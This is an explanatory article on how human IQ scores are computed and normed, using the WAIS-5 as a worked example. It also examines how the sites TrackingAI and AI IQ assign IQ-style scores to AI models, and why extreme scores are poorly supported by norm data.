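# IQ scores for AI systems with uneven abilities

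## What an IQ score is and how it is computed

An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a score that compares a person's results on a set of mental tasks with those of other people of about the same age. People have begun giving IQ scores to AI systems as well, but a system that scores above most people can still miscount the objects in a picture. How informative the score is about an AI system depends on how psychologists compute it and what they assume about the test-taker.

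### From mental age to a rank

Early in the twentieth century, a new French law required all children to attend school, and officials needed a fair way to find the pupils who would struggle. The minister of public education gave the problem to a group that included the psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities*. Binet and Simon's 1905 scale consisted of 30 tests in order of increasing difficulty. Binet expressed a child's result as a mental age, which Dallas Baptist University's *The Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scale* describes as the average age of the children who reach the same score. An eight-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old has a mental age of ten. Mental age is a poor basis for comparing children of different ages, because a two-year lead is much more remarkable at four than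 at fourteen.

The German psychologist William Stern proposed a remedy in 1912, which was to divide:

IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ chronological age

The eight-year-old above gets 125. Lewis Terman of Stanford University adopted this ratio IQ in his 1916 American revision of Binet's scale. *Introduction to "The uses of intelligence tests"* (Minton, 1998) explains that Binet was looking for children who needed help, whereas Terman wanted scores that would fall into a normal distribution (the bell curve), so that a school could place any child by their position in it. To make the scores more finely graded, Terman lengthened the scale from 54 tests to 90 and tested people over a wider range of ages.

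The ratio does not work for adults, because mental performance does not keep rising each year as it does in childhood. Macmillan's chapter gives the example of a 40-year-old who performs as well as the average 20-year-old. The formula gives 100 × 20 ÷ 40 = 50, an absurd score for someone who may be entirely ordinary. The formula also does not ensure that a ratio of 125 is equally rare at ages six and twelve.

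David Wechsler, an American psychologist who worked with adults, dropped mental age. His deviation quotient compared people with their peer group instead, which corrected for abilities that change with age, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wechsler, David*. The score is now called deviation IQ, and it measures how far a person is from the average of a reference population, with the mean set at 100 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15. Test makers chose these two constants to make the new scores resemble the old ones, according to Macmillan's *Deviation IQ Scores on the WAIS*. The word "quotient" is left over from the old scores, which were calculated by dividing by age.

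After that change, an IQ score showed how a person ranked relative to other people. If every adult in a country improved by the same amount, the average IQ on new norms would still be 100. The scale also has no meaningful zero, so an IQ of 140 does not represent twice as much ability as an IQ of 70.

### One test, step by step

The current version of Wechsler's adult test is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, Fifth Edition (WAIS-5), which the company Pearson published in 2024. It has 20 short tests, called subtests. Seven of them, which together take about 45 minutes, produce the full-scale IQ, the figure people usually mean by "IQ".

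Pearson converts raw scores on the WAIS-5 to IQs using a norm sample, a group of people whose results set the conversion. According to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024), Pearson tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band from 70 upwards. It chose them to match the United States census closely on sex, ethnicity, education and region. Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025) reports that 61.8% were White, 15.4% Hispanic, 12.2% African American, 5.4% Asian and 5.3% from other groups. A WAIS-5 IQ is therefore an estimate of how a person ranks among Americans of the same age in 2023, based on the 100 or 180 people in their age band.

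Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024), a sample report for clinicians, lets readers follow the calculation for one person, a 70-year-old woman. These are her results on the seven subtests that count towards the full-scale IQ.

| Subtest | What the examinee does | Raw score | Scaled score, own age group | Scaled score, ages 20–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Explain what two words have in common | 31 | 14 | 13 |
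| Vocabulary | Define words | 40 | 15 | 16 |
| Block Design | Copy a pattern with coloured blocks | 31 | 11 | 8 |
| Matrix Reasoning | Complete a visual pattern | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Figure Weights | Balance a pictured scale | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Digit Sequencing | Repeat digits in numerical order | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Coding | Match symbols to numbers against the clock | 62 | 11 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 82 | 71 |

The raw scores are points earned, and they cannot be compared across subtests. For example, 62 in Coding is not better than 8 in Digit Sequencing. The examiner therefore uses a table for the woman's age band to convert each raw score to a scaled score, on a scale with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Her 31 points in Block Design put her at about the 63rd percentile, which means she did better than about 63% of her age group. On a bell curve, the 63rd percentile is a third of a standard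 deviation above the mean. A third of 3 is 1, so her scaled score is 11.

The last column compares her with people aged 20 to 34 instead of her peers. The same 31 points now give a score of only 8, while her vocabulary score is slightly higher. This pattern is typical. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) compared age groups within the WAIS-5 norm sample and found that processing speed declines steadily from the early twenties, whereas verbal skill peaks at 45 to 54 and stays fairly level into the early seventies.

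Pairs of subtests also yield five index scores on the IQ scale, which requires three subtests beyond the seven. The woman scored 124 for verbal comprehension, 103 for visual-spatial ability, 105 for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), 97 for working memory and 108 for processing speed. The full-scale IQ is computed from the sum of the seven scaled scores, not by averaging the index scores. Her sum is 82, which another table converts to a full-scale IQ of 111. Two of the seven subtests are verbal, two test fluid reasoning and one tests each of the other three areas, so the test makers have given verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning more weight, which works in her favor.

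The weighting does not fully explain why 111 is so much higher than the average of her indexes, 107.4. Most of the rest is a matter of statistics, and it is important for anyone who wants to apply the method to an unusual test-taker. Seven average scores add up to 70, so she is 12 points above the mean. To learn how unusual that is, one has to know how widely such sums vary in the population, and this depends on how strongly the subtests correlate. For *k* subtests, each with a standard deviation of 3 and an average correlation of *r* between them, the standard deviation of the sum is

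3 × √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

With seven subtests and a correlation of 0.5, a typical figure for mental tests, this comes to 15.9. Twelve points is then 0.76 standard deviations, which corresponds to an IQ of 111, as in Pearson's table. If the subtests were uncorrelated in the norm population (*r* = 0), the standard deviation would be only 7.9, and the same total of 82 would give an IQ of about 123, because few people would be above average on nearly everything at once. The composite score, the one number computed from several subtests, therefore depends on how strongly abilities are correlated in humans.

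The same approximation shows roughly how much the norms matter. The woman's answers give her an IQ of 111 when compared with her own age group. Compared with people aged 20 to 34, the same answers give scaled scores that sum to 71, which would be an IQ of about 101.

Norms also go out of date. Americans' results on IQ tests have risen by some 3 points a decade for about a century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so old norms give today's test-takers scores that are too high. Psychologists who diagnose intellectual disability are therefore advised to subtract 0.3 points for every year since the norms were collected. That figure may now be too large. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman compared the scores of 186 people who had taken both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, normed in 2007–2008, with the order of the two tests balanced across the group. The gain was only 1.2 points a decade, or about 2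 points over the interval between the two sets of norms. The sample was small and the pandemic occurred during that interval, so it is too early to say that the effect is permanently weakening.

### From IQ to percentile, and the margin of error

A z-score is a distance from the population mean, counted in standard deviations. The deviation IQ is a z-score in other clothes:

IQ = 100 + 15*z*

To convert back from IQ to percentile, an IQ of 111 means *z* = 11 ÷ 15 = 0.73. In a normal distribution, 77% of people fall below that point, so the woman is at the 77th percentile, which matches the figure Pearson prints. Equal steps in IQ are not equal steps in rank. Moving from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34% of the population, while moving from 130 to 145 takes a person past about 2%. Equal steps in IQ are also not known to be equal steps in ability. Test makers assign the points so that scores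 form a bell curve, so the curve's shape is not evidence of how ability itself is distributed.

People perform differently from day to day, so a score from a single sitting includes some luck. Psychologists quantify this with a test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Reliability averages 0.97 for the WAIS-5's full-scale IQ. Calculating a 95% interval for the woman's score then takes three steps.

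Her best-estimate score is slightly closer to the mean than the score she got, because a high result is a little more likely to contain good luck than bad. It is 100 + 0.97 × 11 = 110.7. The standard error of estimation, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is 15 × √(0.97 × 0.03) = 2.56. Multiplying by 1.96, the number of standard errors that covers 95% of a bell curve, gives 5.0 points either way. The interval is therefore 105.7 to 115.7, which Pearson reports as 106 to 116. A rougher method, common in textbooks, centers the interval on the score she got and uses the standard error of measurement, which Pearson gives as 3.00 for this woman, so the interval is 105 to 117.

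Both intervals are narrow, and they account for fewer sources of error than they seem to. When 201 people took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, their two full-scale IQs correlated at 0.93. Leaving aside any gain from practice, that correlation implies that roughly one person in three will have scores that differ by more than five or six points. Scores vary more between different tests, and among 98 sixteen-year-olds who took both the WAIS-5 and Wechsler's test for children, the correlation was 0.87. Intervals of this kind also do not account for outdated norms or for a test-taker who does not belong to the norm population.

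### Why a single number

It makes sense to add up scores on word definitions, block patterns and strings of digits because these skills are related in people. Those with better verbal skills tend also to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster reactions. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across test-takers, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), which looks for the same pattern in AI models, puts the average correlation in people at about 0.45 to 0.50. The pattern is not limited to rich Western countries. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports on 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests, and all 55 possible pairs of tests correlated positively and strongly.

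Factor analysis is a statistical technique for accounting for many correlations with a small number of underlying dimensions. When researchers apply it to mental tests, the largest dimension is nearly always one that every test partly measures, called the general factor, or *g*. Ilić and Gignac report that *g* accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test performance.

This percentage is close to the average correlation because the two are mathematically related. In the simplest case, *g* is the only thing the tests have in common, and each test correlates with *g* to the same degree, λ. Any two tests then correlate at λ², which is also the share of each test's variance that *g* accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 between tests means that *g* accounts for 50% of the variance.

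In the simple case, half of the variation in each test score comes from *g* and half from other things, such as a knack for that kind of puzzle, or luck. In the sum of seven scores, the *g* parts accumulate while the other parts partly cancel, because someone who is lucky on one test may be unlucky on the next. As a result, *g* accounts for 87.5% of the variation in the total. The usual argument for reporting one number is that the total measures something all the tests share, and measures it much better than any single test does.

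About half the variation in any single test is not explained by *g*, and much of that remainder follows a pattern. For instance, verbal tests correlate more closely with each other than with tests of speed. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges abilities in three layers. *g* is at the top. Below it are about 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed, and below those are many narrow ones. Pearson brought the WAIS-5 closer to the model by splitting an older perceptual reasoning index into separate indexes for visual-spatial ability and fluid reasoning.

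The further apart a person's broad abilities are, the less well a single number summarizes them. The woman of 70 has a gap of 27 points between verbal comprehension and working memory. According to Pearson's figures, at most 5% of people at her level of ability have a gap that large, so her full-scale IQ leaves out a fair amount about her. It leaves out less for most people, but testers learned this by testing people, since it doesn't follow from how the score is calculated.

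Psychologists disagree about how much weight *g* deserves. Some argue that a full-scale IQ lumps together very different abilities and that clinicians should look at the indexes, while others defend the total as the best measurement the test provides. Winter and colleagues note in their study of ageing that Wechsler believed in *g* but also encouraged clinicians to interpret the profile. It is also unclear what *g* is. It may be a real property of the brain that contributes to every task, but tests would correlate just as well if each drew on a different handful of many separate processes, with some overlap, or if skills such as reading helped other skills to grow. The Ecuadorian study tends to favour the idea that skills help each other grow, because tests of word knowledge were especially closely related to *g*. It proposes that knowledge of words and concepts plays a large part in all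 kinds of thinking. Factor analysis would find a general factor under any of these explanations, so finding one does not show which is correct.

### What the score is evidence of

People's IQ scores correlate substantially with how far they go in education. The scores also predict, imperfectly, how well recruits do in training and how well people perform in their jobs, so some colleges, employers and armies have used tests of this kind to choose among applicants. Clinicians use IQ scores to help diagnose intellectual disability. In the United States, a difference of a few points can determine whether a prisoner may be executed, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities.

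BBC Science Focus' *'It's rigged'* calls IQ an incomplete measure of intelligence at best, which is a fairly mild charge, because an incomplete measure can still predict. In *IQ*, the biologist Steven Rose goes much further, calling it a fallacy to believe that intelligence can be measured and that the measurements explain why classes and ethnic groups differ in achievement. Critics have historical reasons for suspicion. Terman held that differences in intelligence were mainly hereditary, and wanted the tests to identify people of low ability so that society could segregate them and control their reproduction. Binet had protested against the idea that a person's intelligence is a fixed quantity. The predictive record does not by itself refute Rose. If people with high scores stay longer in school, that may be because the tests measure an ability that schools reward, because schooling raises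 scores, or both.

Much of this quarrel is about construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the trait it is named after. Validity applies to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so calling the WAIS-5 "valid" is incomplete without saying which interpretation is meant. There is strong support for reading the woman's 111 as a sign that she solves problems of these kinds better than about three quarters of Americans her age, because the score is reliable, the norm sample resembles the population she comes from, and full-scale IQs on the new test correlate at 0.92 with those on its predecessor. None of that evidence bears on whether 111 measures the intelligence she was born with. If she had learned English only last year, even the first interpretation would fail, since her vocabulary score would mostly reflect how long she had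 been studying English.

Test publishers gather evidence on how to interpret scores separately for different groups. For the WAIS-5, Pearson ran separate studies of people learning English, people with autism, people with brain injuries and people with mild dementia, as well as a study on the use of personal protective equipment. Every participant was human, so these studies don't justify reading a language model's score in the usual way.

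## How AI systems have been given IQ scores

Two websites publish running lists of IQ scores for AI models. Maxim Lott, a television producer, runs TrackingAI, where models take an actual IQ test. Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, runs AI IQ, where he converts each model's benchmark results to the IQ scale without giving it an IQ test. Benchmarks are standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. Both sites' scores look like the 111 on Pearson's sample report, but neither site calculates them as Pearson does.

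### TrackingAI: an IQ test put into words

Lott built TrackingAI to follow the political leanings of chatbots and added IQ scores later. Its main test is Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which anyone can take online. Mensa Norway is the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs. Test takers have 25 minutes to complete 35 visual patterns, which get progressively harder. Each correct answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. Scores run from 85 to 145. Mensa Norway describes the result as only an indication and no substitute for a test by a licensed psychologist. The puzzles resemble Matrix Reasoning, which is only one of the seven subtests behind a WAIS-5 IQ, and the test does not measure vocabulary or memory for digits.

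In early 2024 Lott gave chatbots IQ tests of this kind as pictures, and they all failed. But Lott noticed that ChatGPT-4's logic was sometimes correct and the model had misread the image. For *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott therefore translated every Mensa Norway puzzle into words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw it. An invented puzzle in this style might describe a grid with three rows and three columns. The top row shows a square with one dot, a square with two dots and a square with three dots. The middle row shows the same with circles. The bottom row shows a triangle with one dot, a triangle with two dots and an empty cell. A description of each answer option follows, and the model replies with a letter.

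The scoring takes only a little arithmetic. Lott gave each model the whole test twice and averaged the number of correct answers. ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 out of 35, an IQ of 85 on Mensa Norway's scale. Mensa Norway gives no score below 85, so Lott extended the scale downwards, having noticed that each question is worth 3 points in that range:

IQ ≈ 85 + 3 × (correct answers − 13)

A model with 10 correct answers would get 76. Lott put random guessing at 63.5, a score that would place a person in the bottom 1% of the population, and warned readers to treat it as the baseline. The formula gives the same figure if each puzzle has six options, since a guesser then gets 35 ÷ 6 = 5.83 right on average. Lott also simulated a million random guessers and reported what share of them each model beat, a comparison that doesn't depend on human norms.

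Averaging several runs of the test reduces the effect of luck. A pure guesser's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(35 × 1/6 × 5/6) = 2.2 questions, or 6.6 IQ points. Averaging two runs reduces this to 4.7 points. By 2025 TrackingAI was averaging each model's seven most recent runs, which would reduce it to 2.5 points. But every run uses the same 35 puzzles, so averaging doesn't show how the model would do on different ones.

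Mensa Norway's test is on the open internet, so its questions, or discussions of the answers, may be in a model's training data. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, Lott then created a new set of questions and kept them offline to address this problem. Outsiders can't repeat this half of the procedure, because publishing the questions would defeat their purpose.

The scoring method can be published even if the questions stay secret. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that TrackingAI scores both tests against a human mean of 100. The article criticizes the lack of transparency about how answers become IQ points, but doesn't identify the people whose results set the offline mean. Readers can still rank models by their offline scores, but to interpret an offline 116 as "better than 86% of people", they need to know who those people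 are and how they did on the same questions.

CryptoSlate's account includes a prompt with four answer choices, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On Lott's site that prompt belongs to the political quiz, so anyone repeating the IQ test should also ignore it.

### Public scores, offline scores and pictures

Anthropic's Claude 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to pass 100 on Lott's worded version of the public test. That September, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly. *o1 has an IQ of ≈120*, published by What's brewing in AI, reports this as an IQ of 120, though Lott's rule of 3 points a question, extended upwards from 85, would give 121. Every model did worse on the offline questions, but o1 still led. Lott predicted at the time that AI systems would pass 140 in 2026.

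OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test in April 2025 and 116 on the offline one. Among people, those scores would fall in the top 1% and the top 15%. The gap between public and offline scores varied from model to model in CryptoSlate's figures from that month.

| Model, April 2025 | Public test | Offline test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | −20 |
| o1 Pro, text version | 122 | 107 | −15 |
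| o1 Pro, vision version | 86 | 97 | +11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | −9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | −31 |

CryptoSlate suggests that o3's score may have dropped because the public test's structure suits the model better or because the model had seen the material before. A harsher offline scale alone would lower every model's score by a similar amount, but the changes range from a loss of 31 points to a gain of 11. Chance variation between seven-run averages should account for only a few points. The public test therefore seems to inflate some models' scores much more than others', and leaked answers are the most obvious possible cause.

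The pattern is not consistent, though. GPT-4o lost more points than o3 did, and the vision version of o1 Pro improved, perhaps because the offline pictures were easier to make out. According to CryptoSlate, TrackingAI also concedes that keeping questions offline can't entirely rule out indirect exposure or training on puzzles in the same format.

The two versions of o1 Pro were 36 points apart on the public test, or about 12 of its 35 puzzles at 3 points each. Other companies' models showed the gap too. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) ranked 24 models by their public scores in June 2025, and all of the top ten were text-only. CryptoSlate speculates that training a model on images may make its reasoning less efficient. Lott's original explanation is simpler and fits the figures at least as well. The vision version has to work out what is in the picture, while the text version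 receives a description from a human who has already done so and has decided what is worth describing. A person who takes Mensa Norway's test gets no such help, so the text version's 122 comes from an easier task than the one people face.

By May 2026 Lott's prediction had come true on the public test. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gives the OpenAI model a score of 150, above the 145 at which Mensa Norway says its scale ends. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) cites a ranking by the website Visual Capitalist. That ranking also drew on TrackingAI but gave GPT-5.4 Pro 145, the same as Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 141.

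Progress on the offline questions was slower. *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), from the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that successive flagship models had stalled below 130. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then scored 136 in July 2026, according to *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday. Claude 5 Fable followed at 130, and Claude 4.8 Opus and a GPT-5.6 variant called Luna Max scored between about 117 and 123.

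Other GPT-5.6 versions, including Sol and Terra, all scored 136, as did the vision version. The handicap from pictures had therefore disappeared for this family of models on the offline test, only fifteen months after it had lowered o1 Pro's score by 10 points. The identical scores may also mean that the models were answering nearly every question correctly, in which case the test could no longer measure differences between them.

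### AI IQ: benchmark results converted by hand

Shea, best known as a co-founder of the blockchain platform Stacks, launched AI IQ in May 2026 with scores for more than 50 models. VentureBeat's account of the method starts with 12 benchmarks in four groups, which Shea calls dimensions:

- **Abstract:** ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles about patterns in colored grids.
- **Mathematical:** two levels of FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3, and the hardest problems in Tier 4), the school competition AIME, and ProofBench, which asks for proofs.
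- **Programmatic:** Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified and SciCode, which cover command-line work, bugs in real software and scientific programming.
- **Academic:** Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and GPQA Diamond, which consist of expert-level questions, mostly scientific.

Shea draws a curve for each benchmark that assigns an IQ to every possible result, and calibrates it by hand. Some benchmarks are easier than others, or more likely to have leaked into training data, and Shea lowers the top of their curves so that they can't push a model's score above 100. The dimension scores then go into a plain average:

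IQ = ¼ (IQ<sub>Abstract</sub> + IQ<sub>Math</sub> + IQ<sub>Prog</sub> + IQ<sub>Acad</sub>)

A model needs results in at least two dimensions to get an IQ. The calculation lowers the score when results are missing, so a developer can't improve a model's IQ by leaving out its weak subjects. Shea has since expanded the scheme to 18 benchmarks in five dimensions.

A made-up model shows how the formula works. The curve values are also invented, because Shea publishes only the shape of the curves. Suppose the curve for ARC-AGI-2 rises in a straight line from an IQ of 125 for solving 50% of the puzzles to 135 for solving 70%, so a model that solves 60% gets 130. Suppose also that AIME, SWE-Bench Verified and GPQA Diamond are each capped at an IQ of 100, that the model reaches all three caps, and that each dimension score is the simple average of its benchmarks' IQ scores.

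| Dimension | Implied IQ on each benchmark | Dimension score |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1: 120; ARC-AGI-2: 130 | 125 |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3: 132; Tier 4: 142; ProofBench: 130; AIME: 100 (capped) | 126 |
| Programmatic | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 128; SciCode: 126; SWE-Bench Verified: 100 (capped) | 118 |
| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam: 130; CritPt: 133; GPQA Diamond: 100 (capped) | 121 |

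The four dimension scores add up to 490, so the model's IQ is 122.5.

If Shea had a slightly higher opinion of the nine uncapped benchmarks and drew their curves 10 points higher, the same model, with the same answers, would have an IQ of about 130. Pearson settles questions like this with its norm sample, but AI IQ has no norm sample and relies on Shea's judgment instead.

Shea probably could not have avoided this with these benchmarks. Experts wrote FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam to be difficult for the best AI models. If Shea paid a representative sample of 2,000 Americans to attempt FrontierMath's Tier 4, nearly all of them would presumably score zero, and Shea could not use the results to tell an IQ of 120 from one of 140.

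The averaging also differs from Wechsler's method, which accounts for how few people are far above average in everything. If the four dimensions correlated at 0.5 in people, the average of the four scores would have a standard deviation of 15 × √((1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4) = 11.9 instead of 15. The made-up model's average of 122.5 would then be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 128. Even with perfect curves, AI IQ's formula would place strong all-round models too low on the human scale.

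In mid-May 2026, AI IQ's estimates for the leading models were close together: about 136 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 132 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and 131 for both GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, had estimates between 112 and 118. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 131 is 10 points lower than its score on TrackingAI's public test.

o3, GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 have each been given an IQ score of 136, but the scores are based on different tests. o3's came from visual puzzles on a public website, described in words. GPT-5.6's came from private puzzles, with an unexplained conversion to IQ. GPT-5.5's came mostly from mathematics, programming and science tests, with the results converted to IQ by hand.

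AI IQ also publishes an "EQ" for emotional intelligence, half of which comes from EQ-Bench 3, a benchmark in which Anthropic's Claude judges the answers. In case Claude favors Anthropic's models, Shea subtracts 200 points from each one's rating on that benchmark before converting it. Few benchmark makers correct for this kind of bias, and Shea deserves credit for doing so, but the size of the correction is another number Shea had to choose.

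### The case for the number, and the reaction to it

Lott gave modest reasons for ranking models by IQ: the ranking was fascinating, it suggested which chatbots would be most productive to try, and it helped in thinking about AI capabilities and the danger that AI might pose to humanity's survival. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that AI IQ's site calls IQ a metaphor. The main argument for using IQ is convenience. Developers report results on different benchmarks, often the ones that suit them, so a buyer comparing 50 models has to read dozens of tables. A single scale makes the comparison quick, and the site's charts plot each model's IQ against its running cost. The technology commentator Thibaut Mélen found the progress of models much easier to follow this way than on "another giant leaderboard table".

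That is a reasonable case for a single scale, but it does not by itself justify calling the scale IQ. An index from 0 to 1,000 would rank the same models in the same order. Calling it IQ suggests that readers already know what 115 or 130 means, because they know what those scores mean for people. AI IQ puts GPT-4-turbo at about 75 in October 2023, but GPT-4-turbo routinely wrote working computer programs and summarized legal contracts, and very few people with an IQ of 75 could do either.

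Many of the objections when AI IQ launched concerned unevenness. One commentary account called the scores "nonsense" because AI is "far too jagged", meaning that models are much better at some things than others. Another commentator pointed out that GPT-5.5 had reached the top of a well-known knowledge benchmark but failed half the questions on ClockBench, which tests whether models can read clock faces. An average hides such failures, and AI IQ's average doesn't include clock-reading at all.

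Others complained about transparency. VentureBeat points out in the site's defense that Shea names the benchmarks and shows the curves. However, Shea has not released the raw data or the exact conversions. This seems the most damaging of the objections made at launch, because nobody outside can check how a benchmark result becomes an IQ.

One critic called the scores "as useless as human IQ testing", though human IQ tests do predict, to some extent, how people do at school and at work. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, asked what AI IQ predicts for a company choosing a model, and was not sure that buyers can learn anything from it.

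The writer Shubham Sharma asked why Shea didn't just give the models an official Mensa-standard test. TrackingAI comes close to that, but it measures little besides pattern recognition. ETtoday cautions that such a score doesn't show whether a model gets its facts right, uses tools well or can plan a long task. AI IQ covers more of what people use models for, but it doesn't use a test that people have taken.

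Both sites also let readers compare models over time. Lott can give every new model the same 35 puzzles, so a rise from 13 correct answers to 25 is real improvement on those puzzles, provided that the answers haven't leaked. This is true whether or not the IQs assigned to the scores are valid. AI IQ's charts show a rise of about 60 points in 30 months, but the size of that rise depends on how Shea has spaced the curves.

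The benchmarks also become less useful as models approach perfect scores. When AI IQ launched, a critic named Connor Forsyth objected that "ARC AGI 3 disagrees", referring to a newer, harder successor to the two ARC-AGI benchmarks on Shea's list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for the model of that name, along with 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, one of the hardest benchmarks in AI IQ's formula. A better model could gain at most two percentage points on Tier 4. To measure a larger improvement in mathematics, Shea would have to add harder problems and decide, again by hand, how many IQ points they are worth.

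## What happens to IQ scores below 70 and above 130

TrackingAI and AI IQ now give the leading models IQs of roughly 130 to 150. So few people score above 130 or below 70 that test makers have little evidence of what scores in those ranges mean.

The height of the normal curve at *z* standard deviations from the mean is proportional to e<sup>−*z*²/2</sup>. Because *z* is squared, each further 15 points from the mean reduces the number of people by a larger factor than the previous 15 did. About 1 person in 6 scores above 115. The group above 130 is 7 times smaller than that, the group above 145 is another 17 times smaller, and the group above 160 is another 43 times smaller. The curve is symmetrical, so the same figures apply below 100.

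| IQ above | or below | Share of people | Expected among 2,200 people | Expected among 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 70 | 1 in 44 | 50 | 4.6 |
| 145 | 55 | 1 in 741 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 160 | 40 | 1 in 31,574 | 0.07 | 0.006 |
| 175 | 25 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0006 | 0.00006 |

Pearson's norm sample for the current Wechsler test for children, the WISC-V, contains 2,200 children aged 6 to 16, or about 200 for each year of age. The WAIS-5 sample is slightly smaller. On average, a group of 200 children should include 0.27 with an IQ above 145, so about three age groups in four will include none.

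On the bell curve, the best performer in an age group of 200 has an IQ of about 139, and the best of all 2,200 people in the norm sample has an IQ of about 150. The sample provides no direct evidence of which IQs higher raw scores correspond to. The equivalent limits at the low end are 61 and 50. Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability at around 70. An age group of 200 should still have four or five people below that score, but that is a small number to base a diagnosis on.

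### How publishers fill the gap

To turn raw scores into IQs, a publisher first counts how many people of each age got each raw score. With a few hundred people, the counts are uneven by chance, and more children may get 23 right than 22. Statisticians therefore draw a smooth curve through the counts, read percentile ranks off the curve and convert the ranks to standard scores. They also smooth across ages. The WISC-V has a separate conversion table for every four months of age, but 200 children per year of age is only about 67 per table, so each table also uses the results of slightly older and younger children. Smoothing assumes that performance changes gradually with age and that the distribution has no real bumps. Both assumptions are reasonable where there are plenty of people.

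Test publishers have almost no data to smooth in the tails, so they have to extrapolate. They usually take the mean and the spread from the well-populated middle and assume that the bell curve continues.

Pearson normally limits how extreme an IQ score can be. Scaled scores run from 1 to 19, which is three standard deviations either side of the average of 10. Seven scores of 19 add up to 133, or 63 more than the average total of 70. Using the standard deviation of 15.9 estimated earlier for such totals, that is 3.96 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 159, close to the published maximum of 160. Seven scores of 1 give an IQ of 41, close to the published minimum of 40.

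Psychologists who work with gifted children wanted a higher limit on WISC-V scores, and Pearson provided one. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raises the top scaled score from 19 to 28 and the top composite score to 210. Only a few correct answers separate the highest scores. A child aged eleven and a half who earns 28 of the 32 points in Matrix Reasoning gets a scaled score of 18. With 29 points the child gets 20, with 30 points 22, with 31 points 24, and with all 32 points 27. On the bell curve, about 1 in 260 children would score 18 or higher, and about 1 in 137 million would score 27 or higher. The two scores are only four puzzles apart, and a tired child might miss any of them.

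On the same curve, a composite of 210 would occur once in about 9 trillion people, roughly a thousand times the number alive. Raiford and colleagues acknowledge that the new norms concern few children. They expect one child in 20 million to reach a full-scale IQ of 180, and they report that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm sample had any composite score of 150 or more.

Raiford and colleagues checked the extended norms on 108 highly gifted children, a group that took years to find. The norms raised the full-scale IQ of about 43% of them. The group's average rose from 134.9 to 136.3, and its highest score from 156 to 162. They conclude that the extended norms differentiate better among highly gifted children, but any table that added points at the top would spread the scores out. Psychologists put these children forward because they were gifted, so the group can't be used to estimate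 how rare any score is, and that rarity is still calculated from the bell curve.

### Whether the tails are really normal

More people have very low IQs than a bell curve predicts. Down syndrome occurs in roughly 1 in 700 births, and people who have it typically have IQs of around 50. That condition alone therefore puts about 1 child in 1,400 below 50, whereas the bell curve predicts only 1 in 2,330 from all causes together. Other genetic conditions and brain injuries add more. A bell curve is expected when many small influences add up, but a single large influence, such as an extra chromosome, breaks the pattern.

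Scores at the high end seem to follow the normal curve more closely. *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?* (Redvaldsen, 2020) cites a review of ten surveys which found that intelligence follows the normal curve. The WISC-V figures also fit. The curve predicts that about one child in 2,200 will score 150 or more on any given composite, and the WISC-V has 14 partly overlapping composites, so 16 children is not far from the expected number.

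This is weaker support than it looks, because Pearson spaced the points so that these same children's scores would form a bell curve. Surveys of new people are a better test, but these surveys usually use tests whose points a publisher has already spaced in that way.

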